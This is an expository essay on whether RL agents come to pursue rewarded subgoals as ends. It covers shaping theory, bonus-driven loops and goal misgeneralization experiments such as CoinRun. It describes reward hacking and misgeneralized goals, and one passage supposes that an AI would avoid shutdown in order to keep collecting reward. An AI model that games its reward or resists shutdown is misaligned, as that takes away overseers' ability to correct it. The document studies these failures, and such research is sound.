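# Do rewarded subgoals persist as goals? Evidence from generated training levels and exploration bonuses

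## What it means for a rewarded subgoal to become a final goal

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training repeatedly adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Murphy (2025), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, states the aim as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. A policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. In most current work, the policy is a neural network, and training changes its weights a little at a time.

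A reward for the final result alone can be so rare that the agent hardly ever receives it, so designers often also reward intermediate steps or reaching places the agent has not seen. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, treat the choice of rewards as a separate design problem, in which the designer picks the rewards that make the agent best serve the designer's goals, even where the rewards differ from those goals. These extra rewards may have a drawback. Some agents later pursue a step, or a feature that merely accompanied success, when doing so no longer serves the task. One explanation is terminalization, in which an agent comes to pursue a subgoal for its own sake rather than for what it leads to. Several more ordinary explanations fit many of the same observations, and nearly all the evidence comes from small networks that play simple games.

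A made-up game helps distinguish the explanations. The game is a maze with a key and a locked door. The intended goal is to go through the door, which earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode (one play of the game). Fetching the key is a subgoal, whether or not it earns a reward.

### Reward, value and the supply of levels

Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, a reward that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ times its size. The agent's return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 at a door twenty steps away adds 10 × 0.99²⁰, or about 8.2, to the return.

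The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards. In the maze, holding the key has a high value even if the key itself earns no reward, because the agent can now open the door. This difference between reward and value distinguishes means from ends mathematically. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use it to define a common mistake in reward design, in which the designer rewards a state partly for what it leads to, so the reward function treats a means as an end.

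Many of the agents in this literature have two trained parts: a critic, which estimates value, and an actor, which is the policy. Training pushes the actor towards actions that turn out better than the critic predicted. After training, the actor chooses moves without the critic. The two parts can learn different things, as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) found in one of its games, so a preference for keys might be in either part.

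If the maze never changed, a network could do well by memorising one sequence of moves. Procedural generation prevents this by using an algorithm to build many different layouts. Designers can supply these levels in two ways, which are sometimes confused. A fixed mix draws levels from the same distribution throughout training, with, say, 2% of them holding spare keys. A curriculum chooses or orders the levels or the rewards, either on a preset schedule or in response to how the agent is doing. The difference matters for terminalization because the claim is about a change over time. A curriculum can reward the key in one stage and stop rewarding it in a later one. A fixed mix has no such stages, so an experiment that only compares different fixed mixes can show which goal the agent ends up with, but not that one goal turned into another.

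An exploration bonus, also called an intrinsic reward, is a reward for novelty. The training system computes it and adds it to the extrinsic reward, which comes from the task. A count bonus is β/√n for entering a state that the agent has now visited n times, where β is a constant that sets the scale. A prediction-error bonus is proportional to the error that a separately trained network makes when it predicts something about the new state, on the assumption that errors are larger where the agent has little experience. With β = 1, the count bonus falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth without anyone changing it, whereas a reward for picking up a key stays the same until the designer removes it.

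### Subgoal stomp and its successors

The vocabulary of means and ends comes from philosophy. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which instrumental goals are valued for what they achieve and terminal goals are valued for themselves. It adds that which goals count as terminal depends on one's philosophy. Happiness is a terminal goal for a hedonist, while a deontologist may put acting by the moral law highest. An everyday example in the essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* suggests something easier to test. People usually don't drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know it has none. A means stops being motivating once it no longer leads to the end, and an experimenter can remove that connection in a maze.

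Concern about subgoals that persist as goals is older than the agents that now serve as evidence. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a design proposal for AI with benevolent goals, discussed a family of failures called "subgoal stomp", in which a subgoal overrides the larger goal that gave rise to it. In the main example, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and the AI converts the solar system into computing hardware in the process. Yudkowsky described two possible causes. The system might fail to look far enough ahead to notice the damage, or a designer might install as the top goal something that was only a subgoal in the designer's own mind. Neither cause involves the system itself turning a subgoal into a final goal.

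A nearby passage on "habituation" is more relevant. Yudkowsky wrote that shortcuts promoting a subgoal may accumulate and keep promoting it in situations where it makes no sense. He thought this was manageable because an AI that could foresee such errors would try to prevent them, and a designer could record which subgoal each shortcut came from so that the two lapsed together. He also considered whether curiosity, adopted as a subgoal, could grow until it replaced the main goal, and dismissed the idea as anthropomorphic. Positive feedback, he wrote, should not be able to wipe out whole systems of thought "(as in a neural network)". He had in mind a system with explicit, inspectable goals, but the agents people now train are neural networks, the exception he set aside, so his argument applies less well to them.

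Later writers gave the phrase a narrower meaning. *Subgoal Stomp*, a wiki entry last edited in 2020 on LessWrong, a discussion site for rationality and AI, defines it as the replacement of a supergoal by a subgoal, so that an instrumental value becomes a terminal one. Its example is a person who sets out to get rich for the sake of a better life and ends up caring only about money. The entry still uses the same term for the designer's mistake, which is unfortunate because an agent that faithfully pursues a badly chosen goal has not changed.

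*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, a 2018 book chapter by Herd, Read and colleagues, draws on research into human motivation to describe how a subgoal can become a final goal. They call the process motivation drift, in which whatever reliably predicts reward becomes rewarding itself. One of their examples is a Christian who loses the faith but still believes in helping the poor. They think the subgoal outlasts its original reason because it has acquired reward value through association. Their remedy is to hardwire the goals and work out the whole chain of consequences afresh for each decision. They doubt that this takes little enough computation to do everywhere, and they think fixed goals cause problems of their own once a learning system reinterprets the terms in which those goals were written.

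In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) consider trained networks that themselves search through possible plans. They distinguish the objective that training scores from the objective that the network's own search uses. The two can agree throughout training and still differ. For example, training might score a cleaning robot on clean floors, while the robot's learned objective is the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. Its sweeping cleans the floors as a side effect, but if it could scatter the dust again, it would do so in order to sweep more. The robot values sweeping as an end, although its designers wanted it only as a means. A different robot's learned objective might be the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. That robot cleans floors only as a means, and it will vacuum the soil from a potted plant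 if that yields more. A terminalized key would be like the sweeping in the first example, because the agent would value in itself something its designers intended as a means.

Behaviour in training may not reveal which objective a network has. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. A system that maximises presses and one that maximises light will act identically. The timing of the reward gives some evidence of which objective the network has, because the reward arrives with the light, ten seconds after the press. Rewarding subgoals weakens this evidence, because the designer then rewards the press as well as the light.

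Their definition also applies only to networks that run an internal search guided by an objective represented inside the network. They use a separate term, behavioural objective, for the goal that a system's behaviour appears to serve, so even a bottle cap can have one. Few people would assume that a small maze-playing network searches through plans. Saying that such a network "pursues" a key therefore describes, at first, only where it goes and how it copes with obstacles. Any claim about what the network represents would need evidence from its insides.

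### Four cases with one key and one door

The cases that people cite for terminalization differ in what the designer paid for, and when.

Suppose every training level has its door in the top right corner. The agent learns to go to that corner, and still goes there when a test level puts the door elsewhere. The corner is a correlate of success, since reaching it was never itself rewarded and never helped to open anything. CoinRun, the best-known experiment in this area, has this form, with a coin that always lies at the end of the level in training.

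A key is more than a correlate of reward, because it opens the door. Suppose an agent is rewarded only for opening doors, and trains in mazes with many doors and few keys, where every key is worth collecting. In a test maze with more keys than doors, it collects the surplus keys too. Langosco and colleagues ran a version of this experiment with chests instead of doors. The agent does seem to keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful, but collecting keys was never itself rewarded. The result is therefore evidence about unrewarded steps, and an account of how *rewarded* subgoals persist needs other evidence.

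Now suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for each pickup, and the agent can drop the key and pick it up again every two steps. At γ = 0.99, repeating this forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50, while the door is worth at most 10 and ends the game. An agent that keeps picking up the key is doing what the reward favours, so it would be odd to say that its goals had changed. Marklund and colleagues prove for a small example that adding even a slight reward of this kind can make it optimal to stay at the means forever. Novelty bonuses are the same kind of case for as long as the training system gives them. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with a badly specified reward scores well on that reward, while an agent that has generalised to the wrong goal scores poorly on the reward it trained on.

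In the last of the four arrangements, the designer rewards the agent for fetching the key during the first part of training and then stops. This withdrawal test is the only arrangement that directly tests whether a rewarded subgoal persists. It needs a level where the door is already open and the key is down a side passage, because when the door is locked, the agent should fetch the key whether or not it is rewarded for it. If the passage adds ten steps, the door's contribution falls from 8.2 to 7.4, so an agent that makes the detour gives up reward.

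Training also has to continue after the reward for keys stops. A typical policy sees the screen image but receives no signal about reward, so if the experimenter freezes the network before removing the reward, the agent is guaranteed to behave the same way on the same levels. If training continues, the detour to collect keys lowers the agent's return, and learning can remove it. The useful measurement is how long the detour lasts compared with a second agent that had the same training but was never rewarded for keys. Without that comparison, the continued key collecting could be behaviour the agent would have learned even if keys had never been rewarded.

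### Rival explanations, and how to tell them apart

Even a clean withdrawal test leaves several readings open. Suppose the agent still makes its detour to the useless key.

| Rival explanation | How it accounts for the detour | What would favour terminalization instead |
|---|---|---|
| A proxy learned from the start | The network learned "go to keys" and never fetched them because of doors | Copies saved early in training skip useless keys; later copies fetch them |
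| A reflex or habit | The sight of the key sets off a fixed run of moves | The agent finds new routes to the key when the usual one is blocked |
| A value estimate not yet updated | The critic still predicts pay that has ended | The detour outlasts the correction of the critic's estimate |
| Correct pursuit of the reward actually paid | Key or novelty still pays enough to justify the trip | The detour lowers total reward, with every bonus counted |
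| Plain incompetence | The agent cannot find the door, or cannot tell that it is open | The same agent goes straight to the open door when the level holds no key |

Incompetence is the easiest explanation to rule out. Langosco and colleagues test for it formally by asking whether the agent's path is more probable if it is heading for some goal or if it is following a fixed, unoptimised rule. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong place came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 that the path of a policy that got stuck did. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

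A proxy learned from the start is harder to rule out, and there is some reason to expect it. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training which improves a network by small local steps will tend to produce pursuit of proxies first, because connecting the proxy to the real objective takes extra machinery that helps only later. On that view, the network first learns to pursue keys and only later, if at all, learns the reason for fetching them, which is the reverse of terminalization. Testing saved copies of the network should settle the order. However, an early copy can be shown to treat the key as a means only if it has learned what an open door implies, and levels that teach this also train it to leave useless keys alone.

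Herd and colleagues contrast model-based decisions, which predict an action's outcome and then evaluate it, with model-free decisions, which rely on how situations have correlated with reward in the past. A model-based agent that knew the door was open could stop fetching the key at once. A model-free agent has only a learned value or tendency, which takes further experience to change. One could fairly object that, in such an agent, valuing the key as a means differs from valuing it in itself only in how quickly further experience corrects the stale value estimate. But if the critic no longer predicts anything good from the key and the actor's policy still favors fetching it through many further updates, slow learning in the critic is a poor explanation.

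Habit is then the main alternative explanation, since a habit would also persist after the critic's correction. Blocking the usual corridor or putting the key where no trained sequence of moves would reach it helps to distinguish a habit from a goal. If the agent still finds its way to the key under those conditions, even when this leaves it worse off, and long after the reward has stopped and the critic has adjusted, it would be hard to describe its behavior without saying that the key had become one of its goals.

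## What reward theory predicts about subgoals and bonuses

Designers can calculate in advance which extra rewards make it optimal to collect the same key repeatedly. These calculations apply to optimal policies, which have the highest possible expected return, and give a baseline for detecting whether an agent pursues keys as a goal in themselves.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Reward shaping is the practice of adding rewards for progress. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of it that never changes which policies are optimal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) goes through their proof.

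The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on top of whatever the task pays. Over k steps, the discounted extras add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵏ⁻¹[γΦ(sₖ) − Φ(sₖ₋₁)].

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the next, and so on, until only γᵏΦ(sₖ) − Φ(s₀) remains. In a game that never ends, γᵏ shrinks towards zero, which leaves −Φ(s₀). That term depends only on where the agent started, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount and cannot change how the policies rank.

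The same holds for single decisions. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. With shaping, it becomes Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action, the best action does not change. Klassen adds that the identity holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

In the maze, let Φ be 1 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. At γ = 0.99, picking up the key gives a reward of 0.99. Dropping it on the next step gives −1, which is discounted to −0.99, so the two rewards sum to zero. Each step spent holding the key gives −0.01.

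In games that end, the leftover term γᵏΦ(sₖ) no longer vanishes, so an agent could gain by finishing in a state with a high potential. The standard fix, which Grzes proposed in 2017, is to set the potential to zero at the end of every episode (described in Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, 2024).

Ng and his co-authors also tried the method on subgoals, in a grid where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order before reaching the goal. One of their potentials was −((5 − n − 0.5)/5) × t, where n is the number of flags collected and t is a rough estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. This potential rises with each flag, so the agent gets credit for progress. The ideal potential would be the optimal value function V*, since it makes the shaped value of every state zero and leaves very little to learn. A designer who knew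 V* would hardly need to train the agent, but a rough estimate of it can still speed up learning.

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies in any environment. Other changes to the reward function may also preserve them in a particular environment, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set of changes that do.

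### A flat bonus and the loop it pays for

Suppose the designer instead pays a fixed bonus b on every visit to the subgoal. The agent has just collected one payment, can return every two steps, and is ten steps from a goal that pays 1 and ends the episode. If it loops forever, its return is

b(γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …) = bγ²/(1 − γ²) = b × 0.9801/0.0199 ≈ 49.25b.

If the agent leaves for the goal, its return is γ¹⁰, or about 0.904. Looping is therefore optimal once the bonus b exceeds 0.904/49.25, or about 0.018, so a bonus worth less than a fiftieth of the goal reward can keep an optimal agent from ever reaching the goal.

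The threshold falls from about 0.08 at a discount factor of γ = 0.9 to about 0.002 at γ = 0.999, so the more weight an agent gives to the distant future, the smaller the bonus needed to trap it. A time limit helps somewhat, since with 100 steps left and b above the threshold, the best plan is to loop 45 times and then leave just in time to reach the goal.

Giving the bonus only once per episode removes the loop, but it can still make a detour worthwhile. In the maze with the door already open, a ten-step detour for the useless key reduced the door's contribution to the return from about 8.2 to 7.4. If the key lies five steps from the start, a single bonus of more than about 0.82 outweighs this loss, so the agent gets a higher return by fetching the key.

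The best-known case of a loop comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting reward while it approached the goal and losing none while it moved away. Randløv and Alstrøm recognised that their reward function encouraged the circling. In the passage Klassen quotes from their paper, the agent circles its starting point, but Marklund and colleagues describe it as circling the goal.

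Klassen's slides illustrate the problem with a few states. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward step, going forward and back earns 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat this without limit. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each backward step, as potential-based shaping does, the round trip earns −2, the same as without shaping.

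### Bonuses for novelty

An exploration bonus can bias the optimum in the same way. Write E(π) for the extrinsic return of a policy π and I(π) for its return in bonuses. Training on both together favours the policy with the largest E(π) + λI(π), where λ sets the weight of the bonus. Let π* be the best policy for the task. Some other policy π will beat it whenever

λ[I(π) − I(π*)] > E(π*) − E(π).

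Suppose π* earns 1.0 from the task and 2 in bonuses, while π earns 0.9 and 5. Then π has the higher combined reward when λ exceeds 0.1/3, or about 0.033. The inequality also implies that the policy with the highest combined reward gives up no more task reward than λ times the largest difference in bonuses between any two policies. A small λ therefore keeps the loss small, but Forbes and colleagues point out that reducing λ may also make the bonus less useful.

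*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) cites the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent neglects its task to stay with a source of randomness, as a known case of this bias. How strongly it affects trained agents has to be measured by experiment.

A bonus that fades can remove the bias. The simplest way is to lower λ to zero on a schedule, which leaves only the task reward. A count bonus shrinks without a schedule. If the designer replaces the flat bonus in the loop above with 1/√n, where n counts visits over all of training, the bonus drops below the threshold of 0.018 after about 3,000 visits. From then on, leaving for the goal is better than staying.

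Prediction-error bonuses are less reliable. If the environment contains real randomness, the predicting network will keep making errors however much data it sees. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a persistent bonus may bias the trained policy away from the optimum. They recommend rewarding information gain, which measures how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works. They prove that this bonus converges to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about the dynamics and rewards.

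Forbes and colleagues instead convert the bonus into potential-based form, so that it does not need to fade. Their proof covers bonuses that do not depend on the future. They report that the conversion kept agents from settling on a suboptimal policy in the game Cliff Walking and in DoorKey, a small grid game with a key and a locked door.

Removing the bias corrects only what training optimises. Even if training continues, an agent that has stopped trying the route to the door gets no evidence that the door is now the better choice.

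### When the wrong reward works better

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) began a line of work suggesting that even a careful designer may want to reward subgoals without using a potential. A reward function usually both guides the agent and measures its success, but this work separates the two roles. The designer has a fixed measure of success, comparable to evolutionary fitness, and searches for the reward function that leads the agent to the highest expected success. That function need not equal the measure of success. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) developed the idea with two computational experiments.

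The two can differ when the agent is limited. Suppose the agent in the maze plans only five moves ahead, the key is four steps away, and the door is fifteen steps beyond the key. If only opening the door is rewarded, no plan the agent can consider leads to a reward, so it wanders. Rewarding it for picking up the key puts a reward within its range, and it will now open the door more often, even though the designer doesn't care about keys. An agent with unlimited foresight would gain nothing from this, since optimising the true reward already gives it the best possible score. The proxy helps only because the agent is limited, as Sorg and colleagues argued when they wrote that internal rewards mitigate boundedness.

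This makes it harder to treat pursuit of a useless key as a fault. A designer might reasonably accept some wasted trips to get a better average over all mazes. The agent would not have changed its goals either, because getting the key was an end in its reward function from the start. Animals may be in a similar position. Marklund and colleagues mention the view in evolutionary biology that desires for food and play seem hardwired, although they affect genetic fitness only indirectly. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, conclude from the same evolutionary perspective that there is no sharp distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic reward, and that rewards lie on a continuum of directness.

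The best proxy can also change as the agent learns. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that improves an agent's reward function using experience from the agent's own lifetime. Such a method could in principle reduce the reward for keys when that reward stopped helping.

### A small error with a large cost

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, which appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026, is about how bad things can get when a reward function confuses the two. The answer depends on the environment. Marklund and colleagues build an example with three states:

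| State | True reward per step | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Trying to move on succeeds with a small probability ε |
| Instrumental goal (the means) | −1 | The agent can stay, or move on to the terminal goal |
| Terminal goal (the end) | M, a large number | The agent returns to the common state |

They measure success by the average reward per step over an unlimited time. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always tries to move on spends about 100 steps in the common state for every one at the means and one at the end. It earns a total reward of about 99 every 102 steps, an average of about 0.97. An agent that stays at the means averages −1, the worst possible result.

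If the designer mistakenly sets the reward at the means to 1 and leaves the other rewards unchanged, the agent that keeps moving receives 101 per 102 steps, or about 0.99 per step, while the agent that stays at the means receives 1 per step. Staying is now optimal, even though the mistaken reward is only a hundredth of the terminal goal's reward.

Marklund and colleagues call a proxy reward a conflation of degree β if, after rescaling and adding a constant, it equals (1 − β) times the true reward plus β times the optimal value function. Under the theorem, for any minimum β above zero, a large enough terminal reward M and a small enough ε make the optimal policy for the proxy stay at the means forever. Their proof uses an ε below β/3 and an M above 9/β². For β = 0.1, the proof needs an ε below about 0.033 and an M above 900. For β = 0.01, it needs an M above 90,000. Milder conditions might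 be enough, but the proof relies on a very lopsided environment to show that slight conflation can cause severe harm.

Marklund and colleagues identify two features behind the result. High-reward states must be hard to revisit, and some high-value states must be easy to revisit but give rewards well below the average. A maze that ends when the agent opens the door is an extreme case of the first feature, and a key that the agent can pick up at will comes close to the second. The theorem covers only the three-state example, though, and they leave a general version to future work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real cases.

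V* is the ideal potential for potential-based shaping, yet giving the agent V* directly as a reward can produce the worst possible policy. The direct reward gives the agent credit for being in a good state, whereas shaping gives it credit for moving to a better one, so an agent that stays at a subgoal gets no credit from shaping.

Designers can make this error unintentionally. One common method fits a reward function to people's choices between short stretches of behaviour. The method assumes that people judge only the rewards within each stretch, but they may also consider where the stretch leaves the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this when comparing single steps from the same starting state, the fitted reward equals the value function plus a constant, given unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states. With this complete conflation, the three-state example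 no longer has to be extreme. If ε = 0.01, staying at the means is optimal for any M above about 1.01.

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward function. The agent stayed at the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key. The learned function rewarded it for being in a promising position, and it could collect that reward indefinitely. More speculatively, an AI that receives reward for steps towards its own shutdown might avoid shutting down so that it could keep collecting reward.

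### From optimal policies to trained networks

These results all describe which behaviour would score best, which isn't enough to show that a subgoal has become a terminal goal. But they do show that some behaviour isn't evidence of one. As long as a bonus is large enough to make looping or seeking novelty the best-scoring behaviour, the bonus is enough to explain it.

Once the loop is no longer rewarded, it is no longer optimal, but the theory does not predict how long training will take to remove it. Being optimal on the training levels also does not determine how an agent behaves on other levels. If every training maze has a locked door and one key, then "fetch the key" and "fetch the key if the door is locked" earn the same return, and the agent might carry either rule into a maze with an open door. Theorems about mixes of training levels address part of this problem, but the reward function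 alone cannot determine how the agent will behave outside training.

Potential-based shaping has the same limitation. It guarantees that the best policy for the shaped reward is also the best policy for the task, but the agent is still rewarded each time it picks up the key. A network could learn from those rewards to seek keys and keep seeking them in unfamiliar levels. The theorem of Ng and his co-authors therefore does not prove that shaping leaves no lasting tendency to pursue subgoals.

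The subgoal reward itself may not matter. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compares two learners that keep explicit estimates of Q. One receives potential-based rewards, while the other receives none but starts with the potentials added to its estimates. Wiewiora proves that they make the same updates throughout learning and that, for a broad category of policies, their behaviour is indistinguishable. A record of rewards for the subgoal therefore does not by itself show what a learner now values. The proof is about Q-value learners and may not extend to the actor-critic networks in many of the experiments.

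### Turner's argument that reward is not the aim

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made a more general case against reading goals off reward functions in his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. His argument begins with what reward does during training. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the update after an action a in state s is

change in weights = α × G × ∇ log π(a|s),

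where α is the step size, G is the return that followed the action, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in weight space that makes the action more probable. Reward enters only through G, as a multiplier. A large G strengthens whatever computation in the network led to the action. Nothing in the formula requires the network to represent reward, let alone to want it. Turner concluded that deep reinforcement learning agents would not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake.

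If Turner is right, a network that has collected many keys for reward might contain a rule for approaching keys, opening doors or approaching small yellow objects. His argument makes terminalization easier to imagine, since any goal the network has is probably not reward, and a key is an obvious candidate. But it gives no particular reason to expect the goal to be the key rather than the door. It also weakens the prediction that a flat bonus will produce a loop. If the agent always leaves after its first pickup, it never receives a second bonus, so no update strengthens the habit of going back.

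Some learning algorithms do converge on the policy with the highest return, given enough exploration and a small enough environment. It seems right that such an agent will behave in training as if it wanted reward, whatever its actual goals, which is why the looping calculation remains a sensible baseline for small games. However, the guarantee of convergence covers only situations the agent has explored, and large networks trained for a limited time have no such guarantee.

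Agents that plan raise a different difficulty, because they may use something like reward when they choose. According to the introductory essay *Reward Function Design*, actor-critic systems generally judge complex plans by the learned value function rather than the true reward function. Training pulls the value function towards the true reward, but the two differ in unfamiliar situations. Turner's point therefore partly holds, since the planner pursues whatever its value function rates highly. If that function still overrates keys, the planner will work out routes to them.

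Critics also reply that a sufficiently capable agent would model where its rewards come from and act deliberately to get them, so one could predict its behaviour without knowing its deeper reason for wanting them. Turner's side can answer with the example of a person who plays a video game for a high score but would not want to get one by cheating. That player studies the scoring closely and looks just like a score maximiser until a chance to cheat comes up. The dispute matters less for the small game-playing networks that most of the evidence on subgoals comes from. They probably have no model of where reward comes from, so Turner's description of reward as a multiplier on updates fits them well.

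## Tests that move the reward: CoinRun and the maze agents

If reward only multiplies updates, nothing in training favours learning about a coin over learning about the place where the coin always lies. An experimenter can find out which one the network learned by moving the coin after training. Langosco and colleagues did this in 2022 with agents trained on Procgen, a set of simple arcade games with algorithmically generated levels. The agents mostly kept going to the old place. They clearly failed to learn the intended goal, but it is less clear that this failure has anything to do with means and ends.

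### A coin that moves

CoinRun is a platform game seen from the side. The agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the episode and gives the only reward, which is 10. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 different levels for 200 million time steps. For the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random spot the agent could reach.

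The agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally passed the coin and went on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues classified missing the moved coin and reaching the end as goal misgeneralization, and dying or getting stuck on the training levels as a failure of capability.

The number of coins an agent collects cannot by itself show whether an agent was seeking them, because the levels run from left to right and an agent on its way to the end will touch some coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues measured how often the agent would hit a coin that it could not see. Suppose an agent collects 60% of visible coins. If it also hits 60% of invisible ones, seeing the coin makes no difference, but if it hits only 30%, it must be heading for many of the coins it sees.

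By this comparison, the coin had some effect on the agent's behavior, since even after training only with coins at the end, the agent missed the moved coin less often than the baseline predicted. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, got a clearer result with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. They trained agents with ten random seeds and tested each on 1,000 episodes. The average reward was nearly identical with visible and invisible coins, which suggests that these agents hit coins only by chance. In both studies, the problem largely went away when some training levels had the coin elsewhere.

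### A second baseline, and an attempted fix

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and compared the trained agent with a baseline that ignores the screen and switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right. The baseline got the coin in 55.50% of levels. The standard trained agent, which they tested on 50,000 levels with moved coins, got it in 59.13%.

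With that many levels, the standard error is only about 0.2 percentage points, so the 3.63-point gap is unlikely to be sampling noise. But it doesn't necessarily mean that the agent was seeking the coin. A trained agent avoids monsters and lava, so it survives longer and passes more coins. Armstrong and colleagues thought this explanation plausible and looked at what the agent did in individual levels. In one, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in plain view behind it.

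The invisible-coin baseline suits this question better than the random mover, because it hides the coin while keeping the agent's skill the same. The random mover lacks that skill too. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the 2022 one, and report that one of the earlier paper's authors confirmed the difference in baselines and found their scoring reasonable. Their random-mover baseline is still useful because it shows that a policy with no goal collected nearly as many coins as the trained agent, so a rate of around 59% is very weak evidence about goals by itself.

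They ran the replication mainly to test a fix called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), a proprietary method from Aligned AI, where Armstrong works. ACE looks for several reward functions that would all explain the training data, so that the agent doesn't have to settle on the one that is easiest to learn.

The agent first trained on ordinary levels. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins without reward, going mainly right and saving the images from its first 50 steps. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A "prudent" agent that maximised the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of levels.

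In the other version, a person chose between two images, each typical of what one candidate reward function rewarded. This single choice determined which function the agent used. After 100,000 more training steps on levels with moved coins, with that function as its only reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. It also went back for the coin in the level where the standard agent had stayed at the wall.

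That is a real improvement, though the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Some of the gain may come from practicing on levels with moved coins, which the standard agent never did. The method is also proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check it. The more useful result for terminalization is that the training data, including the rewards the agent had already received, supported both reward functions, so choosing between them required a person's answer.

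### The cheese and the yellow line

Langosco and colleagues found much the same in a maze game in which a mouse looks for cheese. The layout changed from level to level, but in training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. This is somewhat better evidence of goal pursuit than the run to the right in CoinRun, because the path to the corner often leads away from it for a while, and an agent that only pressed "up" and "right" would get stuck behind a wall.

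In a second maze experiment, the reward was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the agent could not rely on position to find it. The test mazes instead contained a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, with a margin of error of about six points either way), excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. Training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, so Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization only on the assumption that the designer wanted lines.

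"The agent prefers yellow" is a poor description of what happened. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents to find out where the preference came from. They first noticed that the original maze often hid the objects from the agent. The game shrinks its image from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before passing it to the agent, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. In many of the 102 trials, the agent may have had no visible red line to choose.

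Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed this difference by using a small 5 × 5 maze and redrawing the objects in pure colours. The first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most strongly preferred the gem, but several had no preference. Agents could again reach an object by accident. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

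When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line over the gem. The likely explanation is that screens encode yellow as full red and full green with no blue, so a network can detect a yellow line from either the red or the green channel alone. A network that relies on the green channel will detect a yellow gem but may miss a red line. In mazes with a plain black background, agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one, and their choice predicted fairly well whether they would take the yellow gem over the red line (R² = 0.56). Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the agents had learned to detect the object through one colour channel, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary.

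So two agents trained with the same reward function and procedure can end up with different preferences because of the seed alone. If one chose the gem and another chose the line, an observer might wrongly suspect that the designers had rewarded them differently.

### Goal or reflex?

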